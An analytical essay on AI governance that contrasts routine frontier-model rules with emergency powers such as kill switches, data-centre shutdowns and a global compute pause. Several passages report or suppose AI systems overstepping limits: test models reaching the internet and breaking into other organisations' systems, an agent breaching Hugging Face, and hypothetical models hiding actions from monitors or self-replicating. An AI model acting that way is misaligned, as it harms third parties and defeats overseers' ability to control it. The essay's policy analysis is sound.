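# Emergency measures and routine regulation in proposals to control advanced AI

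## Advanced AI, the computing power behind it, and the rules that now apply

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), emergency measures are drastic, supposedly temporary interventions that a government may use only once a stated condition holds. They range from shutting down a data centre to cutting the world's supply of computing power. Proposals for controlling AI often pair such measures with routine regulation, meaning rules that legislatures and agencies make and enforce by ordinary procedure and that apply all the time to everyone they cover. Examples include duties to test a model before release, report accidents and pay for harm. In 2025 and 2026, three American states enacted routine rules, while lawmakers in Washington proposed combining such rules with a power to shut AI systems down.

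### Frontier models and compute

Nearly all of these rules concern frontier models, which a California Legislature bill analysis described as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Lawmakers in the United States have defined these models more precisely by the number of computing operations used to train them. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training, including any later rounds that adapt an existing model, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same figure.

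An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 20,000 such chips working together without a break would need about two months. This is why frontier models are trained in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips with fast connections between them, and why only a handful of rich companies make them.

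An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, engineers pass huge amounts of text and other data through the chips while software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but a popular model serves millions of people, so running it also fills data centres.

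A ban on large training runs prevents new models but leaves existing ones in service, whereas closing data centres stops both training and use. A trained model's weights are a file that can be copied. A thief would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

The processing power behind both activities is usually called compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train the top models grew about 1.5 billion times over fourteen years. It treats compute as the most practical thing for governments to control, because chips are physical objects that pass through a few chokepoints between factory and buyer. A government could track chips with a register and identity checks on customers, and restrict them through export controls, production quotas or hardware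 that limits how much arithmetic they can do. It could also shut down large clusters remotely if the hardware allowed it. The paper argues for building a global "pause button", and one of its authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, but it acknowledges that some of these measures are not ready and that the hardware changes are the least ready.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. California's lawmakers acknowledged this in SB 53, noting that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and they required a state department to review the definitions every year. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated 22 July 2026, also provides for regular review, but it only lets officials raise the compute threshold.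 If dangerous models come to need less compute, officials would have to lower the threshold to cover them.

### Misuse and loss of control

Emergency measures are meant to address malicious use of AI and malfunction, up to and including loss of control. The California Legislature named both dangers in its findings.

In a case of misuse, someone asks a model for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the model supplies expertise that the person could not otherwise have found. Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own. Current models can already work as agents that take a long series of steps towards a user's goal, writing programs and using other computers. Training shapes this behaviour only imperfectly, so a model may pursue a goal by means that nobody wanted. The fear is that such a model could also hide what it is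 doing from the people monitoring it, or start copies of itself on machines elsewhere. If it had copied itself, switching off the original computer would not stop it.

The three state laws cover both dangers in their definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

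Some writers are concerned about far worse harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write about human extinction caused by an AI that greatly exceeds human ability and has goals its makers did not intend. They want an international halt to dangerous development before any such system exists. A good deal of the disagreement about how drastic a power should be arises because some writers are thinking about fifty injured people and others about human extinction.

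There is some evidence that models exceed the limits set for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar testing incidents. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer lost the ability to switch its model off, so the incidents fall well short of loss of control. They do show that the barriers around a model under test can fail, and containing a model in a serious case would depend partly on those barriers.

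The two dangers also call for different remedies. The police can arrest a person who misuses AI, and a company can close that person's account. If a system is out of control, there is nobody to deter, and once it has spread beyond its developer's machines, the chips it runs on may be the only thing left to act on. Proposals to cut compute across a whole country or the whole world make the most sense as a response to that case.

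### Routine regulation in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models, but some states have passed their own laws. California enacted SB 53 after the governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, and the legislature's analysis called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

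| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

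Only California's act is binding so far, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard, since a company that offers a frontier model nationwide will offer it in these states too.

The central duty is to publish a safety framework. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects its weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must then follow the framework. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so a cautious developer takes on stricter obligations than a careless one. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outsiders played in them.

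All three acts shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to the state to 24 hours when it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. A developer that lost control of a model that had not yet hurt anyone would have to report it only if the case fitted another heading, such as a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring. The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops the injury requirement for both theft and loss of control, which makes its reports much more useful as an early warning.

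Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines the company's internal controls, and the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework but does not have to judge whether the framework was any good.

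The fines are small for firms of this size. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment cut both maximums by 90 percent to bring them closer to California's.

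Older law still governs almost all liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no right for private citizens to sue over a violation. California's act has no such provision, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, but it leaves fines to the attorney general and gives a right to sue only to employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing. All three acts leave other legal duties intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary claim for damages and try to prove that the developer was at fault.

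The European Union's AI Act is broader, but its rules for the largest general-purpose models are similar. The Act set a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Companies whose models exceed it must assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can update the threshold without a full vote of the Parliament, and Al Ramiah and colleagues present this flexibility as a model for keeping pace with the technology.

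At the federal level, the arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to which the auditors report. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the text is not legally enforceable but leaves open the possibility of later legislation. It adds that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the Accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. CNA's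 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. It had not released the text by 9 September, when advocacy groups used Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to make it public. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Senate negotiations on legislation were at a standstill in late September, with no prospect of committee action before the November election.

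### Mild duties and a drastic power

None of the state acts lets an official order a dangerous model shut down. Several proposals would add that power to duties much like those above. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has paired liability rules with a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Among the shutdown bills of 2026, the FRONTIER Act is the clearest example because it contains both routine duties and a shutdown power.

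The routine half of the U.S. House of Representatives bill closely follows state laws. It would require developers to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit, and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. These duties would apply to a company based on what it builds, earns and spends, without anyone having to show that its models are dangerous, and they would have no end date. Officials would write the detailed rules once, through the normal process of public notice and comment, and apply them to every company covered.

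The other half lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model or the model's use. The Secretary must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and set out the facts and reasons in writing. The order must name the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and state the criteria for lifting the suspension. The Secretary must repeat these steps for each new order.

Yet both halves rest on the same definition of catastrophic risk. If that risk is serious enough to justify shutting down a company's main product, it is unclear why the law should require little more than paperwork and audits until the danger is imminent. It is also unclear why any official should have the power to shut down a model if the risk is too uncertain to justify strict rules now.

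## What makes a measure an emergency measure

The FRONTIER Act contains an annual audit, which is clearly routine regulation, and a shutdown order, which is clearly an emergency measure. Other proposals of 2026 are harder to classify, including compulsory drills for data centres, a halt to new construction, and a government test that AI products would have to pass before release. Politicians and journalists also use "kill switch" for arrangements as different as a button that a company presses, an order that an official gives to a company, and the closure of a whole data centre.

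### Five features

The main reason to keep a measure in reserve is that using it would harm third parties. An audit takes up the developer's money and staff time but hardly affects anyone else. If an official shuts down a widely used model, the hospitals, software firms and students that rely on it lose access, even though they did nothing dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, directs officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules.

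Routine rules apply continuously. The annual audit in Illinois, for example, will take place whether or not anything has gone wrong. An emergency measure takes effect only after a stated event or finding, called its trigger, and its designers generally hope nobody will ever need it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after determining that one of the incidents listed in the bill had occurred.

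An emergency measure is also meant to end. Vitalik Buterin's soft pause would be temporary. The state acts on frontier models have no end date, because the models will need testing for as long as companies make them. An intended end is the least reliable of the features, because ordinary statutes sometimes carry expiry dates and the AI Kill Switch Act sets no fixed term for its orders.

The timing of the hearing is a better guide to whether a measure is an emergency measure. Under the same bill, the Secretary could fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the company could object only afterwards. Ordinary procedure hears objections first because a few months' delay usually does little harm, while emergency procedures are meant for cases where that delay could be disastrous.

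Finally, emergency measures differ from routine rules in who makes the decision. A legislature or agency writes a routine rule for a whole class of companies, usually after publishing a draft. In an emergency, one official or a small group makes a judgement about a named company, based on facts that outsiders may be unable to check. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement.

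An emergency measure must have a trigger, since a rule that already applies is not in reserve. But many mild measures have triggers too, and a triggered measure is more of an emergency measure the more it harms people other than its target. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a single suspicious account, which is quick, temporary and triggered by a particular event, but harms only the account holder. An order to run a model 5 percent slower is close to ordinary supervision, while an order to run it 95 percent slower is effectively a shutdown.

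### Drastic, urgent and last resort

"Drastic" describes how much a measure stops, "urgent" how soon it must happen, and "last resort" how it compares with the alternatives. A measure can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often confuse them.

Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed a drastic form of routine regulation. Her amendment appears in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of changes that peers had put forward by 21 August. A company offering certain AI products would have to show that they could not cross "red lines", such as evading shutdown, replicating themselves in ways that put data at risk, or helping hostile groups develop biological weapons for attacks on infrastructure. The government's AI Security Institute would have to approve each product before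 anyone could offer it in Britain, so a developer that failed the test would lose the entire British market. Despite its strictness, the rule is not an emergency measure, because it would apply every day to every product in the class.

Urgent measures can be quite mild. The 24-hour deadline in the state acts only requires a developer to send a report. A later list of amendments from the UK Parliament shows that the British government has proposed its own urgent procedure in the same Bill. Ministers could order an essential service to stop using a supplier's equipment if it threatened national security, and would normally consult the service and the supplier first. Parliament would normally approve in advance the regulations that set out which organisations can receive such orders. If ministers declared that they could not wait for a vote, they could make the regulations immediately, but these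 would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The declaration would not require ministers to show that they had run out of other ways to deal with the supplier.

A last resort need not be urgent either. A regulator that withdraws a company's licence after years of warnings and fines is using its last resort, but it can take months to do so.

"Last resort" is best known from the ethics of war, where it means that a state may fight only after peaceful means have failed. The political philosopher Michael Walzer pointed out in *Arguing About War* (2004) that nobody can meet this condition if they take it literally. A government can always send another diplomatic note or call another meeting, so it never reaches the last option, or at least never knows that it has. The literal reading would therefore make every war wrong, however just its cause.

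The same problem would arise with a shutdown, because an official dealing with a dangerous model could always call the company again, order one more test or slow the model down further. The last-resort condition makes sense only as a comparison with milder measures, and it is met when none of them would work in the time available.

Suppose a model is copying itself to outside servers and will finish in an hour. Engineers could find and block the route, but they would need a day. The company could cut off customer access in minutes, but this would not stop the copying. Shutting the model down is then the last resort, even though nobody has tried anything else. If the copying were going to take a week, the engineers would have time to block the route, and a shutdown would no longer be the last resort.

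So the options officials have prepared matter much more than the order in which they try them. If a government has built only an off switch, the off switch will be its last resort in almost every case, because no milder measure will be ready in time.

### A permanent duty and an occasional order

An official can sign a shutdown order quickly, but the order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. A popular model may run on thousands of chips in several data centres, some of which belong to other firms, and customers may have built it into their own products. Somebody has to work out in advance how to shut the model down everywhere it is used without losing evidence.

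A workable shutdown law therefore has two parts. One is a permanent duty to maintain the equipment, legal authority and practice that make a shutdown possible. The other is the occasional order to carry one out. Only the order is an emergency measure. The duty is routine regulation because inspectors can check compliance at any time and companies pay for it even if no emergency ever comes.

A kill switch can itself be dangerous, because anyone who gains control of it can use it. In the Commons debate on the British Bill on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Members on several sides treated those switches as a serious threat. In the same debate, the House was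 considering a proposal to put a kill switch into data centres.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of compute, priced at American cloud rates. The state acts set a similar threshold in operations rather than dollars. Their 10²⁶ operations would cost about $83 million if a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $3 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the bill's threshold will rise in practice unless officials lower the dollar amount. The bill directs the Secretary to update the definitions annually.

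The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. State laws use the same figure but count all of a company's revenue. Under the federal bill, a very large company with a new frontier model would not be covered until the year after the model had brought in $500 million. A company that never offered its models to anyone else would never be covered, however powerful the models were. The bill also exempts organisations that provide AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

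The bill's rules, due within 90 days of enactment, would require each company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. These capabilities would not help once outsiders had downloaded a model's weights, although how developers distribute weights is one of the bill's factors for deciding which developers to cover.

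The bill's most useful idea is a series of milder steps between doing nothing and shutting down, which it calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A company might slow the model's answers, admit fewer users, allocate fewer chips or disable one capability, such as writing attack software. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm to third parties. With these steps ready, a full shutdown would less often be the only measure that could work in time. However, the bill requires the Secretary only to consider mandating the framework. An understaffed department could comply with the bill by writing rules that required little more than an off switch.

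Once the Secretary found that a listed incident had occurred, the order could require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what to expect, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this by audit or inspection. Unlike deletion, a shutdown would be reversible, because the company could restart the model from the preserved weights and investigators could still study it.

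A company that neglected the permanent duty could be fined up to $2 million a day. Disobeying an order could cost it $20 million a day, or $500 million in 25 days. These penalties are much heavier than those in the state acts, though very large developers could afford to defy an order for a while if they thought it mistaken.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. His position has improved because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the chamber's agenda from January.

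The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach gave the bill much of its momentum, but the bill might not have covered it. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing.

#### Leaving the switch with the company

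Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would permanently require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The developer would decide when to use it. In the terms used here, the bill is a product safety rule, like the requirement for an emergency stop button on a factory machine, because it gives the government no emergency power.

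There are good arguments for letting the company hold the switch. Its engineers will usually notice trouble first and understand it best, and they can act without waiting for a cabinet secretary to consult two colleagues. This arrangement also gives no politician a power to silence a company for the wrong reasons. But the company would lose revenue and customers as soon as it used the switch, while most of the harm from waiting might fall on other people, so its managers would have a strong reason to hope that the problem was smaller than it looked. A company-held switch works well against accidents that the company wants to stop, but much less well when the company and the government disagree about whether there is an accident.

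Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. According to Anews, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. Instead, Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

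Paul objects to how widely the permanent duty applies, and the objection would hold whoever controlled the switch. The thresholds in Lieu's bill resolve most of it, since a doctor's surgery would fall far below $500 million a year in revenue from a frontier model. But if the prescription software runs on a frontier model, it stops when the model stops, even though its maker is far too small for the law to cover. Backups and advance notice would help more in that case than a narrower definition.

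### The British "last-resort powers"

Unlike Lieu's proposal, the British one would let a minister close data centres as well as AI systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it in June 2026 as New Clause 12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for services such as energy, water and health. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), the text published by the UK Parliament, lists eleven other sponsors, a mix of Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

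A data centre may serve banks, shops and public bodies that have nothing to do with the AI system, so closing one can harm third parties much more than stopping a single model. But the closure does not depend on the AI company's cooperation or on its ability to tell which of its machines are affected.

Sobel's clause describes the standing capability in more practical detail than Lieu's American bill, which requires a capability but no exercises to test it. Under Sobel's clause, data centres used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain secure channels for ministers' instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are valuable because an untested switch may fail or turn off something unexpected. After a shutdown, data centres would have to report on what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repetition before reopening.

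The clause would only let ministers create the shutdown power through later regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could decline to make them. Ministers could use the power if they reasonably believed that AI had contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause's title calls this a last-resort power, but it is only an emergency power, because ministers would not have to consider whether a milder measure would work in time. A few more words would be enough to add that requirement.

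The Bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version of the clause, which appears in the UK Parliament's list of amendments. It extends the permanent duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, wherever the system runs, and adds prison terms of up to two years for neglecting them. "Substantial scale" means that the AI is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The duties would therefore apply to a cheap model in wide use but not to an expensive one still in the laboratory. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

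Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea in September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. This is true and would be a strong objection to a British soft pause, but it is a weaker objection to the amendment, whose definition of an emergency begins with a compromised network, such as one that an essential service relies on. Cutting that network off from a malfunctioning AI system could protect it even if the system kept running abroad. A British order could also apply to any British data centre that hosted the system.

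Instead, the government has chosen to collect more information. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment on how AI security incidents occur and how to prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. By the time MPs debated the Bill again, the Lords had added an AI clause. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that this clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller, who works for the company HelmGuard, complains that reporting a near miss remains voluntary.

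This kind of information would help a minister decide whether to use a shutdown power, but it can't replace the power itself. Burnham has since called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That principle is hard to reconcile with his government's decision in September.

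### A moratorium and a slower pace

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres until Congress enacts national safeguards. The measure is drastic because it would impose costs on builders, cloud customers and every company counting on more compute. The word "moratorium" also suggests that it would be temporary.

The moratorium is ordinary legislation in its other features. The halt would start when the law took effect, without any finding that a particular model had become dangerous. Congress would debate it beforehand, and it would apply to everyone, so no official would decide case by case. It would end when Congress passed new rules, so it could end while the danger was growing or continue long after the danger had gone. The moratorium would do very little in a sudden emergency, because existing data centres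 would keep running existing models. It belongs with the permanent limits on compute, even though its sponsors intend it to be temporary.

The calls in 2026 to pace AI development are harder to classify as emergency or routine measures. They include a statement by employees of AI companies and a September essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Some people in the industry regard the situation as urgent. Also in September, LBC reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race towards self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

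If Hubinger is right, the danger is greater than most emergencies for which governments have special powers. But a danger that builds over ten years leaves time for hearings, votes and published rules, so its size alone does not justify skipping them. A law requiring all developers to train new models more slowly from next year would be routine regulation, though very demanding. It would become an emergency measure only if the slowdown depended on a trigger, such as a finding that a model had begun to improve itself without human help. A voluntary agreement among companies would be neither, because no public authority would order it.

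A pacing rule and Buterin's soft pause could rely on the same controls on chips. Under a pacing rule, companies would bear the cost of the restriction from the first day. Under a soft pause, they would pay only for the preparations unless an emergency came, but the pause would fail if nobody recognised the emergency in time.

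## The argument for holding compute restriction in reserve

Supporters of a reserved power such as the soft pause want governments to pay for the preparations now and to cut compute only if an emergency comes. Their argument has four premises:

1. Restricting compute harms many harmless uses of it.
2. Nobody knows yet whether or when the world will need a restriction, and later evidence will be better.
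3. A standing capability to restrict compute costs little while nobody uses it.
4. Once the danger shows, governments can apply the restriction in time.

If all four are true, governments should build the capability now but restrict compute only when a trigger is met. Owners of office buildings reason the same way about sprinklers. Water ruins an office, so the sprinklers stay off until there is a fire, but the pipes are cheap and the water usually arrives before the fire has spread.

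Many people who build frontier models accept something close to this argument. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

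### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin (2025) gave the clearest version of the argument eighteen months earlier, in *d/acc*. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, a programme to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics who worked on AI safety had told him that this would take too long. They estimated that AI as capable as humans was three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous technologies down. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his earlier writing, so he asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and the time was short.

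He began with two reasons for caution. The first is that lawmakers tend to fit rules too closely to current technology. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for about $6 million, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 moved much of the cost from training to running. The second is that governments usually exempt their own militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from safety rules, although he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI disaster.

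Buterin's first choice is liability, because it applies however developers build their models. He would start with users, who decide what a model does. If users had to pay for harm, they would want tools that did what they asked, and developers would have less reason to build systems that pursue goals of their own. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and to the developers. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable when an AI takes it over and uses it to do serious harm, which would give almost every organisation a reason to secure its computers.

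Liability has limits, some of which Buterin concedes. It does not reach militaries or anyone else who is in practice above the law. Courts also award damages only after the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody to sue it.

He would turn to the soft pause only if convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. The 90 to 99 percent cut would last only one to two years, but he thinks a year of treating the problem like a war could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Governments would build the capability to impose the cut once liability looked too weak, but would use it only if there were warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence was beginning to risk catastrophic damage.

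One way to prepare would be to register industrial AI hardware and verify where it is, but Buterin prefers a more technical method. Manufacturers would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip, and the chip would keep running only if it received digital signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Since every chip would accept the same signatures, the bodies could not authorise one company's chips without authorising everybody's. If any of the three declined to sign, all the chips would stop within about a week.

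This all-or-nothing design addresses Buterin's worry about militaries. A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its friends, but nobody can easily exempt a chip that needs the common signature. Buterin contrasts his plan to limit everyone equally with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then force limits on China.

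The scheme excludes consumer hardware, so he aims for 90 to 99 percent rather than everything. Reaching the last few percent would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops and coercing small countries, both of which he regards as dystopian. He expects the weekly check to help keep the scheme from expanding, because laptop owners would find it annoying enough to resist having it extended to them.

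Buterin criticised SB 1047 for relying on compute, and his soft pause relies on it too, but in a different way. SB 1047 set a threshold based on the cost of training a single model, and better methods can lower that cost. The soft pause would cut the total computing power available, whether companies were using it to train models or to run them. Buterin argues that a tenfold to hundredfold cut could decide whether humans win a fast contest with a runaway system. He still calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. The pause is meant to give people time to build better defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

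The proposal soon had a rival in the data centre moratorium. Sanders endorsed the idea in December 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Buterin replied on X the next day that a slowdown would be good ("slowdown gud"), but that it would be more useful to build a "pause button" for "a future more critical moment" (post reproduced in part in energys@Brenda, 2026, *Vitalik*). He also welcomed a debate that would treat huge clusters differently from small-scale hardware (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). By July 2026 he was proposing "slowdown triggers" that governments would agree in advance, with development continuing as usual until one of them occurred (Srugim, *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*).

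### What a restriction would cost

A 90 percent cut would leave a tenth of the world's compute for all uses, harmless or not, and somebody would have to ration it. People would also wait longer for whatever AI would have helped to discover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Buterin also takes such delays seriously, and argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that technology had improved life so much in the past century that the gains outweighed even the great wars.

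However, some restrictions would be far less disruptive than a 90 percent cut. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The plan would stop the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years, while the public kept using existing models.

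Buterin himself has moved in this direction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, many of which proposed bans or moratoriums. Five days later he wrote on X that slower growth in compute "seems quite net good". According to a summary of his reasons by Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he expects the delay to be short, because better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could have done in two. He also thinks that the world needs the time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks, and that slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less than a year, because research depends on many things besides AI.

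A defender of the reserve argument can reply that these less disruptive restrictions serve a different purpose. So few people would suffer because the restrictions leave existing machines running, but for the same reason they, like the moratorium, would not help against a dangerous model already in use. Amodei's concern for patients who need future treatments also applies to a ten-year halt in training, even if every current service survives.

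The premise that restriction is harmful is therefore strong for a deep cut in existing compute but much weaker for slower growth, because nobody yet depends on data centres that have not been built. Governments could consistently hold the soft pause in reserve while slowing construction, and Buterin's posts taken together come close to that position. Amodei has suggested another measure that would apply from the start, a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes him as arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little. The reserve argument does not show that governments should delay measures that do so little harm.

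### Waiting for better evidence

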